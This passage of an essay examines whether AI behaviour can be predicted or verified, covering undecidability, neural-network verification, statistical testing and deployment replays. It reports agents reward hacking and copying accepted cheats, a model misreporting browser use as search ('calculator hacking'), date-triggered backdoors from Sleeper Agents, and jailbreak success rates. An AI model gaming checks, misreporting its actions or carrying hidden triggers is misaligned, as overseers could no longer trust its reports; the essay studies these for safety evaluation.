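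The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose that a system counts as safe if it answers question A correctly, and that the modification makes it answer A in the way it now answers question B. For any machine T and input I, one can write a system that answers A correctly straight away, but answers B correctly only after T has halted on I. This system is known to be safe now, but an algorithm that could always tell whether such systems will stay safe would solve the halting problem. So whether safety can be predicted across a change depends on the kind of change, which developers can partly control. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of changes can take it outside his theorem.

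Further training, the most familiar way a learned system changes, doesn't fit the first assumption. Two models could give identical outputs but have different weights, and the same additional training could then change their behaviour in different ways. The theorem as he proves it doesn't cover this case. That doesn't make prediction easier, since someone would need to know about the weights as well as the behaviour. But a developer who retrains a model can test the new version before releasing it, and doesn't have to predict everything about it from the old one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking takes time, so the system must either wait or act unchecked in the meantime. But waiting is a normal part of the process for a company that releases a new model every few months.

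He summarises his results as a choice between safety and generality, in which only "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. By "narrow" he means a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, so a chatbot with fixed weights would be narrow even if it could discuss contract law and write software. As with Landry's and Ellen's definition of general AI, the conclusion doesn't apply to today's chatbots.

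Gumbau Mezquita has two further arguments about checkers. One is that any test of finitely many inputs will pass a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others. This is right, but he also claims that every checker that finishes must examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, which overlooks that a checker can read the code. For example, the code of a program that doubles whole numbers is enough to establish that every output will be even, without testing every input.

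The Riemann proof suggests that the other claim is also wrong, that only a general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. It took Claude to find the proof, but the programs that checked it were far simpler and couldn't have found a proof of anything. They checked only one piece of Claude's work, not Claude itself, but for many purposes the work is what people want checked.

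### How far deployed systems fit the assumptions

All of these undecidability results assume that a checker must handle arbitrary programs, and that inputs, memory or running time have no limit. A language model used as a chatbot doesn't meet these assumptions. It performs a limited number of operations for each token, and its developers cap the length of both the conversation and the reply, so it always halts. Its random draws don't change this, because one can treat the random numbers as another finite input. A finite check could therefore settle any precise question about its outputs, given enough time and computing power.

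Agents come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. An agent may have a large store of files, permission to run code it has written, and no fixed time limit. If its storage were unlimited, the question of whether such an agent would *ever* take some action would be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could answer it correctly for every agent. In practice, an agent runs on rented computers until it finishes the task or the money runs out. This makes the question decidable, but there are too many possibilities to check. Predicting what an agent will do is therefore like trying to prove that a large program has no bugs. A programmer can't rely on a tool that works for every program, so she must either find a method that suits this one or limit what it can do.

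## How hard is prediction when the system is finite?

Trying every possible input would settle any precise question about a chatbot's outputs, but it would take far too long. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all. Whether people can predict such a system in practice depends on whether quicker methods exist.

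### Problems that take too long

Complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its statement. Suppose the statement is 100 symbols long and a computer performs a billion steps per second. A method that takes n³ steps for n symbols finishes in a thousandth of a second, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years. A problem is *intractable* if every method for solving it becomes impractically slow on some cases as they get longer, though most cases may still be easy.

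The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, filling in a very large sudoku grid may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is easy. An *NP-complete* problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and these problems are intractable only if that belief is correct.

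NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, though it may need more than exponential time. The hardest problems in these two classes, called NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete, are intractable even if every problem in NP turns out to be tractable. A problem that is "hard" for a class is at least as hard as every problem in the class.

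### Can an allowed input give a forbidden output?

The *reachability* problem is to decide whether any allowed input makes a neural network give a forbidden output. The network is given, and simple inequalities define the sets of allowed inputs and forbidden outputs. For example, one might want to know whether any photograph that differs only slightly from a given picture of a stop sign gets a higher score for "speed limit" than for "stop".

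The simplest networks consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. This rule, called ReLU, makes each neuron a kind of switch that is on when it outputs its sum and off when it outputs zero.

Guy Katz and colleagues had argued in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for such networks, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. The proof turns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x gives "not x", and

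1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 when none is. The network adds up these results. If the puzzle has three conditions, an input that produces the output 3 is a solution. A fast method for reachability would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

A network also accepts fractions, and an input of ½ would satisfy both "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A", although no true-or-false value of A can. Katz and colleagues had added a small component to exclude fractions, but it still allowed some. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

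Sälzer and Lange also showed that reachability is still NP-complete when the network has only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and a single output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer version of the work, traces the difficulty to working out which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once that is specified, only a set of linear equations and inequalities remains, which standard methods solve quickly. If a network has only a few ReLU neurons, one can try every combination.

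Someone who answers "yes" to a reachability question can prove it by producing the bad input, since anyone can run the network on it. But a guarantee is a "no" answer, and some correct "no" answers probably have no short proof.

### Two to the power of 300

ACAS Xu is an experimental system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each of its networks has only 300 neurons, but each neuron can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

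Most of these patterns can't occur, because the networks take only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. By a standard result in geometry, 50 neurons can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, each with its own pattern. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is still far too many to try one at a time.

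Verification tools try to rule out patterns in bulk. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand, a network with three neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

Suppose x is between 3 and 4 and y is between 1 and 2. Then x − y and y are always positive, so the first two neurons are always on and the third is always off. This leaves one of the eight possible on/off patterns. Under that pattern the output is (x − y) + y, which equals x, so it cannot exceed 4. If the ranges of x and y overlapped, the first neuron could be either on or off, and a verifier would split the problem into two cases.

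Bollig's second example has the same structure but messier weights, more like those that training produces:

0.07 + 0.24 ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y)

This network also gives roughly the larger number in two tests, returning 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. But for 10 and 0 it gives 10.853, because the second neuron switches off when y is much smaller than x. Neither test included such a case, so together they were misleading. If both inputs are between 0 and 10, only three patterns of active neurons can occur. Three short calculations therefore guarantee that the error is never larger than 0.853 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

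This works well as long as most switches are settled in advance. Each unsettled switch can double the number of cases, so a hundred of them could, in the worst case, leave a verifier with 2¹⁰⁰ cases to check.

### Transformers

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer has layers of neurons and also layers of *attention*, which bring information to each token from other places in the text. Attention computes a score for each of those places and averages their information, giving more weight to places with higher scores.

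Theorists usually study transformers that read a text and output "yes" or "no", and ask whether any text gets a "yes". This is reachability for texts, and "yes" could stand for any behaviour people want to rule out. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is undecidable for idealised transformers, which accept texts of any length and calculate with as much precision as they need. It is still undecidable if the number of digits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

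The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. Given a set of tiles and rules about which can go next to each other, the puzzle is to decide whether they can form a triangle that starts with one particular tile and ends with another. To turn this into a question about texts, we write out the triangle row by row. For each tile, attention retrieves the next tile in its row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a few neurons check that the rules allow both pairs. The transformer outputs "yes" only if the text describes a correct triangle. The rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine, so no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a correct triangle exists.

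They relied on "hard" attention, which ignores everything except the highest-scoring places, whereas real language models use a function called softmax that gives every place some weight. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that the problem is also undecidable for softmax transformers, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count tokens and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could output "yes" only if x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. A text with three a's and two b's would pass. But Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

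Neither proof applies to deployed models, which have a maximum input length and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that either limit makes the problem decidable, but not easy. With a maximum length, it is NP-complete if the problem statement gives the maximum in tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete if it uses ordinary digits. The classes differ because complexity theorists measure difficulty against the length of the statement, and writing a million takes seven digits or a million tally marks. In practice, a computer can easily run a model on one million-token text to check that it gets a "yes", but finding such a text is hard.

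With fixed-width numbers and no maximum length, the problem is decidable. Limited precision makes some texts indistinguishable to the model, so one can cut parts out of any long enough text without changing the model's answer. If any text gets a "yes", then one of at most exponential length does, so a search up to that length settles the question. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard if the model can use any scheme for encoding the positions of tokens. The proof again uses hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether it carries over to softmax.

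All these results concern methods that are both sound and complete. Like Rice's theorem, they do not rule out a sound method that sometimes gives no answer.

### When a readable model would be too big

Replacing the learned system with a model that people can read might avoid the difficulty. A natural choice is a *finite automaton*, which is a flowchart with a fixed number of boxes. For each symbol in the text, the reader follows the arrow labelled with that symbol to the next box, and the last box gives the answer. To find out whether any text gets a "yes", the reader only has to check whether some path of arrows leads from the start to a "yes" box.

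*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) showed that such a flowchart can be *doubly exponentially* larger than the transformer it describes. The proof uses transformers that accept a text only if it lists the successive values of a very large counter. The text works like a table in which each row is one value of the counter and each digit has a label giving its column. Labels of n binary digits can distinguish 2ⁿ columns. For each digit, attention retrieves the most recent digit with the same label, which is the one directly above it, and a simple rule checks that the change was correct.

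The transformer can be fairly small because it applies the same rule everywhere. But a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits has 2^(2ⁿ) values, so the shortest text that the transformer accepts is at least that long. If an automaton accepts any text at all, it must accept one with no more symbols than the automaton has boxes, because a longer path would visit some box twice and we could cut out the loop. An automaton that accepts the same texts as the transformer therefore needs at least about 2^(2ⁿ) boxes. For n = 10, this is roughly 10³⁰⁸.

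Other formats help only partly. Temporal logic formulas, which use terms such as "since" and "until", can still be exponentially larger than the transformer. So can recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time while updating a fixed-size memory.

Confirming that a readable model is correct can be equally difficult. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that determining whether two transformers give the same answer on every text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether a transformer ever outputs "yes". Even a model as simple as "it always outputs 'no'" can therefore be intractable to confirm.

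This makes a flowchart of everything a language model does look impractical, but it doesn't rule out a readable model. The theorem limits particular formats, and people can choose a format to suit the system. For example, the counting transformer accepts texts that count correctly from zero to the top. That English description is enough to predict its answer to any text, without drawing a flowchart of 10³⁰⁸ boxes.

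The hard cases are also far from anything a deployed model will meet, because they need texts of perhaps 10³⁰⁸ symbols, which no computer could store, and attention that retrieves exactly one place at a time. Bergsträßer and colleagues left the succinctness of softmax transformers to future work, and they describe the evidence on whether training can produce very succinct transformers as mixed. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters, since these might be easier to verify. The NP-completeness result is more relevant to chatbots because it still holds when texts are short.

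### Running a copy

Intractability is much less of a problem if the input is known, because a copy of the model will give the same output, apart from small numerical differences. But the copy takes as long to run as the original, and there may be no quicker way to predict the output. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every orbit in between, but an irreducible process has no such shortcut. Irreducibility is different from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting point grow until they spoil a forecast. An irreducible process can be slow to predict even when its rules and starting point are known perfectly.

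Irreducibility bears on Landry's third requirement, simulating the system's outputs, and on Ellen's question about whether machinery can compute effects as fast as they spread. It limits how quickly people can predict something, but not whether they can predict it. Suppose a chatbot takes ten seconds to write a reply and this calculation is irreducible, though nobody has proved that for any trained language model. A copy will also take ten seconds. A company that wants to know the reply before the customer does can run the copy first, or hold back the original's reply while checking it.

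A copy of an agent and its surroundings could show in advance how the agent will affect a company's finances over a year only if the copy ran faster than the real thing. Copying also doesn't help with inputs that nobody has thought of. Each run shows what the system does with just one of the 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, so copying can predict individual outputs exactly but can't guarantee how the system will behave on every prompt.

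### Prediction at a coarser scale

People rarely need to know every detail of a system's behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) studied whether irreducible processes become easier to predict when some detail is left out.

They used Wolfram's own examples, the *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of black or white cells. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

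Rule 146 is one of these. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three, counted a group as black only if all three cells were black, and looked at the row only every third step. At this scale, its behaviour exactly matches that of rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid black stretch therefore loses one group from each end every three steps. A stretch of 300 cells makes up 100 groups, so it is gone after 150 steps. We can calculate this without simulating the individual cells.

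They simplified 240 of the 256 rules in some such way. The other 16 included rule 30, which is famous for looking random. They couldn't tell whether these 16 were impossible to simplify in principle or only needed more computing power.

Rule 110 was the most important case because it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that they counted as proven to be irreducible. The strongest prediction they could prove was that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the starting row. They called this result trivial, but it is a guarantee about an irreducible system, and it would be sufficient if that sequence were the only dangerous one.

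People concerned with safety usually can't choose their question to suit the system. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any simplification that worked, but a hospital needs to predict whether a chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose, and that may not be one of the predictable features.

*Prediction* (2010) uses the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, each of which becomes impossible to track after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to forecast because it averages over all of them. The share of a chatbot's replies that are in French is a similar average. A single disastrous reply is more like the path of one molecule, and averages are little help in predicting it.

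### What verifiers can handle

If a problem is NP-complete, some cases are probably very hard, but the cases people care about may not be. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve logic puzzles with millions of variables, even though these puzzles are NP-complete. Neural network verifiers have made similar progress on a smaller scale. The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

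Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving that the network had the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. The tool works much like the three-neuron example, calculating the range of values each neuron can take and splitting the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to settle it.

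The networks in the competition varied enormously in size:

| Network | Task | Weights | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sorting sentences into two classes | about 4,000 | the class stays the same across a range of similar sentences |
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft on turns | about 13,000 | the advice meets set conditions over a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | recognising objects | 68,000 to 76,000 | the answer survives a tiny change to every pixel |
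| VGG16 | recognising objects | 138 million | the answer survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. When only one pixel of an image can change, most of the switches in even a very large network stay as they were, so the verifier has few cases to consider. The transformers are much smaller than VGG16, but attention involves multiplication and softmax, which are harder to bound than switches. Their designers deliberately kept them to two or three layers, and they identify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

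Verifiers make mistakes too. Under the stricter of two scoring systems, three of the seven tools gave some answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these came from one tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have to trust a tool that reports there is none. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want to require tools, in the long term, to supply proofs that others can check.

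Current verification methods are far from being able to handle large language models. A model with a hundred billion weights is more than a million times larger than the competition's vision transformers, and a useful guarantee about it would have to cover far more than tiny changes to a single input. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of current verifiers, and Bollig warns that scale is a central concern even for networks with millions of weights.

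The safeNLP problems come closest to checking a chatbot. They use two small networks, one that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that deals with medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. A developer could use a network like this to screen messages before they reach a larger model, but the guarantee would cover only the small network, and a user could still phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

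## Can the inputs be known in advance, or sampled well enough?

Landry's first requirement is to know what inputs a system will receive. Nobody can list them for a language model. There are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of that length.

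Nobody can check every possible input, but auditors can estimate how often a system behaves a certain way by testing a random sample. A pollster needs about 1,000 randomly chosen voters for a margin of error of three percentage points, whether the country is as small as Iceland or as large as India. Similarly, the sample size an auditor needs doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

The auditor needs a sample of the inputs the system will receive, which can be hard to get. People may start using the system in new ways, or search for inputs that make it misbehave, and an agent's own actions produce most of its later inputs.

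### A million test prompts

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested testing a language model like any other complicated software, by sending it a million prompts and studying the statistics of its outputs. He thought language models suited this approach because they produce each token in a simple way, with a single pass through the layers.

Suppose a developer does this and none of the million outputs is harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The highest rate that still gives a clean record a 5 per cent chance is therefore the solution of

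(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same calculation for a test of 100,000 conversations at OpenAI. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

A million clean tests therefore can't rule out a rate of three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful outputs a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests. That is only three days of ordinary use, so a large company could perhaps afford the computing, but it would also need a reliable way to judge three billion outputs.

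Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". They showed that testing cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the threshold Landry borrowed from aviation. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig.

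A common way to avoid this problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours, independently, they would rarely all fail together. But experiments have shown that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence to the necessary accuracy would take as much testing as before.

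The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and then sees a system run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is about n/(n + m). After a million tests without a failure, the chance of a billion uses without one is about one in a thousand. They also considered other evidence, such as the record of similar products and the quality of the development process, and concluded that it helps but doesn't make up for the limits of testing.

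These results support Landry at aviation's threshold. But they concern ordinary software, which programmers wrote line by line, and millions of people board aircraft that depend on such software. The limit comes from counting failures, not from how learned systems work.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A test that records only whether the model misbehaved doesn't show how likely each prompt is to cause misbehaviour. A dangerous request sent a thousand times may get 998 refusals and two useful answers, and a single try would probably miss those two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of bad answers to a given prompt its *elicitation probability*. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

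The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, for example, that it halves:

| One prompt in … | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
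| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would see only the first two rows. Every prompt in her test would have worked less than one time in fifty, but she could predict that one in 100,000 will work more than a third of the time. Statisticians use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. They fitted the trend to the ten highest values in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, then forecast the highest value in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

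The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results.

The average error was much worse, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute difference was below two percentage points. But if a model will answer a billion requests, a failure rate of one in a million rather than one in a billion means about a thousand failures instead of one.

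In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained key information. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested ordinary use with 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each set, they measured the probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average.

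This improves on the rule of three, but it assumes that risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password, its elicitation probability may be close to zero for every other prompt, and the trend in those values would not reveal the password. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their sample and assumed that future prompts would come from the same distribution.

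Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how to steer sampling towards rare events, which could supply more accurate elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes estimating rare events from the model's structure instead.

### When use differs from the tests

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 0.1 per cent of conversations about cooking and 2 per cent of conversations about medicine. If 10 per cent of conversations are medical and the rest are about cooking, the overall rate is 0.29 per cent. If the medical share grows to half, the rate rises to 1.05 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who predicts this shift can calculate the new rate from the old test results by giving the medical conversations more weight.

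New kinds of input are harder to deal with, because reweighting the sample can't help if it contains none of them. If a share s of future inputs is of a new kind, and the rest resemble the tests, the overall rate can exceed the measured rate by as much as s. This hardly matters for common behaviour. If a chatbot replies in French 10 per cent of the time, and one input in a thousand is new, the rate can't rise above 10.1 per cent. For rare behaviour, the new inputs can matter more than everything in the sample. After a million tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 failures in a billion uses. But if one input in a thousand is of a new kind, there could be a million more, because the tests included no inputs of that kind.

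People who want a model to misbehave search for the inputs that a random sample would miss. Gray Swan, the testing company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, pays people to do this in public competitions, which had involved 8.5 million conversations by December 2026. In the November 2026 competition, the most resistant of 24 models failed in 0.3 per cent of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4 per cent. Even against the most resistant model, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and share successful ones, so the rate may climb once somebody finds a prompt that works.

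Landry's worry about mass testing was feedback, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. People publish what ChatGPT gives them, web crawlers collect it, and the next version trains on it. Landry acknowledged that this loop is slow, but pointed out that Google's game-playing programs had learned within days by training on their own games. He thought such loops make it impossible to describe the range of inputs or outputs, or to know in advance which quantities to measure. The system may then settle into a stable pattern of behaviour that turns out to be catastrophic.

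Feedback doesn't always prevent measurement, though. Every move in a chess game depends on the moves before it, but players still have meaningful win rates because each game starts afresh. A tester can similarly treat an agent's whole task, from the first request to the last action, as one trial. The feedback then happens inside the trial, and the usual statistics apply to tasks, provided that the test environment responds as the real one would.

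A trial has to be big enough to include the feedback between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that ran on six leading models and could see one another's work. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the check had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

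Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams. Landry warned about this kind of mistake, but Vaid measured the higher rates by testing groups. The cheating also continued after the group's task ended. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no shared work to look at, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. A trial that ended with the first task would have missed this.

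Some feedback loops never restart, because there is only one internet and one economy, and each generation of models trains on data from a world that the last generation helped to shape. Nobody can draw a random sample of such histories, so Landry's objection holds for predictions about where they will lead over decades. Over shorter periods, developers can measure how much the inputs have changed and test again.

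### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later checked the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

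OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test uses a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half and the two methods could be compared, the forecast got the direction of the change right in 12 and the usual test in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the cruder method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was more accurate than the replays for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replays had no advantage on average, because many of the rates had barely changed. But they were closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to be warned about.

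The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, they also replayed GPT-5.4's *own* conversations, which removes any effect of changes in what users write. Most of the large errors remained, so these came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' inputs shifted between releases, but much less than Landry's argument suggests. Williams and colleagues caution that this might not hold after a big jump in what models can do.

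Calculator hacking also bears on Landry's claim that nobody can know in advance what to measure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no existing test covered it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on replayed conversations and found that the search would have caught the problem before release. A single example of a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence, but it shows that testers can sometimes find things they hadn't thought to look for.

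Replays are of little use for predicting very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Testing agents is also a problem, because giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. At first, a model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, after they gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other help.

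Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for ordinary chat were fairly accurate, with errors averaging roughly a factor of three across all categories. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The old conversations contained little of the work that people now give to agents, so they provided little evidence of how agents would behave.

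### "Tell the truth until …"

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks testing cannot make a language model's behaviour predictable. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit everything the model does before that date, so no earlier test can show which one it has learned. There are infinitely many rules of the second kind, and Arvan concludes that safety tests can provide only an illusion of safety.

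The date has now passed, but the argument still works with 2036 in its place. It closely resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the mid-twentieth century. Something is "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than blue.

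Goodman's puzzle applies to everything we learn from experience. "Aspirin relieves headaches" and "aspirin relieves headaches until 2036" fit the same clinical trials. If Arvan's argument showed that tests of a model are worthless, it would show the same about tests of aspirin. It would also count against much of his own solution, which is to rely on police, military and social pressure, as we do with people. Deterrence, unlike correcting misbehaviour after it happens, depends on predicting that threats will keep working, and "obeys the law when threatened with punishment until 2036" fits the record as well as the same claim without the date.

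The infinite number of bad rules doesn't help Arvan's argument either, because infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. For example, if the first has a probability of 1/200 and each of the others is half as likely as the one before, they add up to 1/100. Tests can't change the relative probability of two rules that predict the same results, so that ratio has to come from something else. If "tell the truth" was a hundred times more probable than all its late-acting rivals combined before the tests, it still is afterwards.

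One possible reason to expect that a model won't start lying after a certain date is that it would need a way to detect the date and a second way to behave, and networks tend to learn simple patterns more readily than complicated ones. Another is that training shifts weights in directions that improve the model's score, and a habit of lying that never shows up in training can't improve the score directly. The habit could still appear as a by-product of something useful, or because somebody trained it in deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used examples of both behaviours to train models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who knows what went into the training data therefore has evidence about hidden date triggers that no test of the finished model could provide.

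Simplicity doesn't always favour honesty, though. "Say what the graders will approve of" is about as simple as "tell the truth", and it earns a higher score wherever the graders make mistakes. The two rules give the same answer when the graders can check it, but may give different answers when they can't. The approval rule doesn't depend on an arbitrary date, and training could well produce it.

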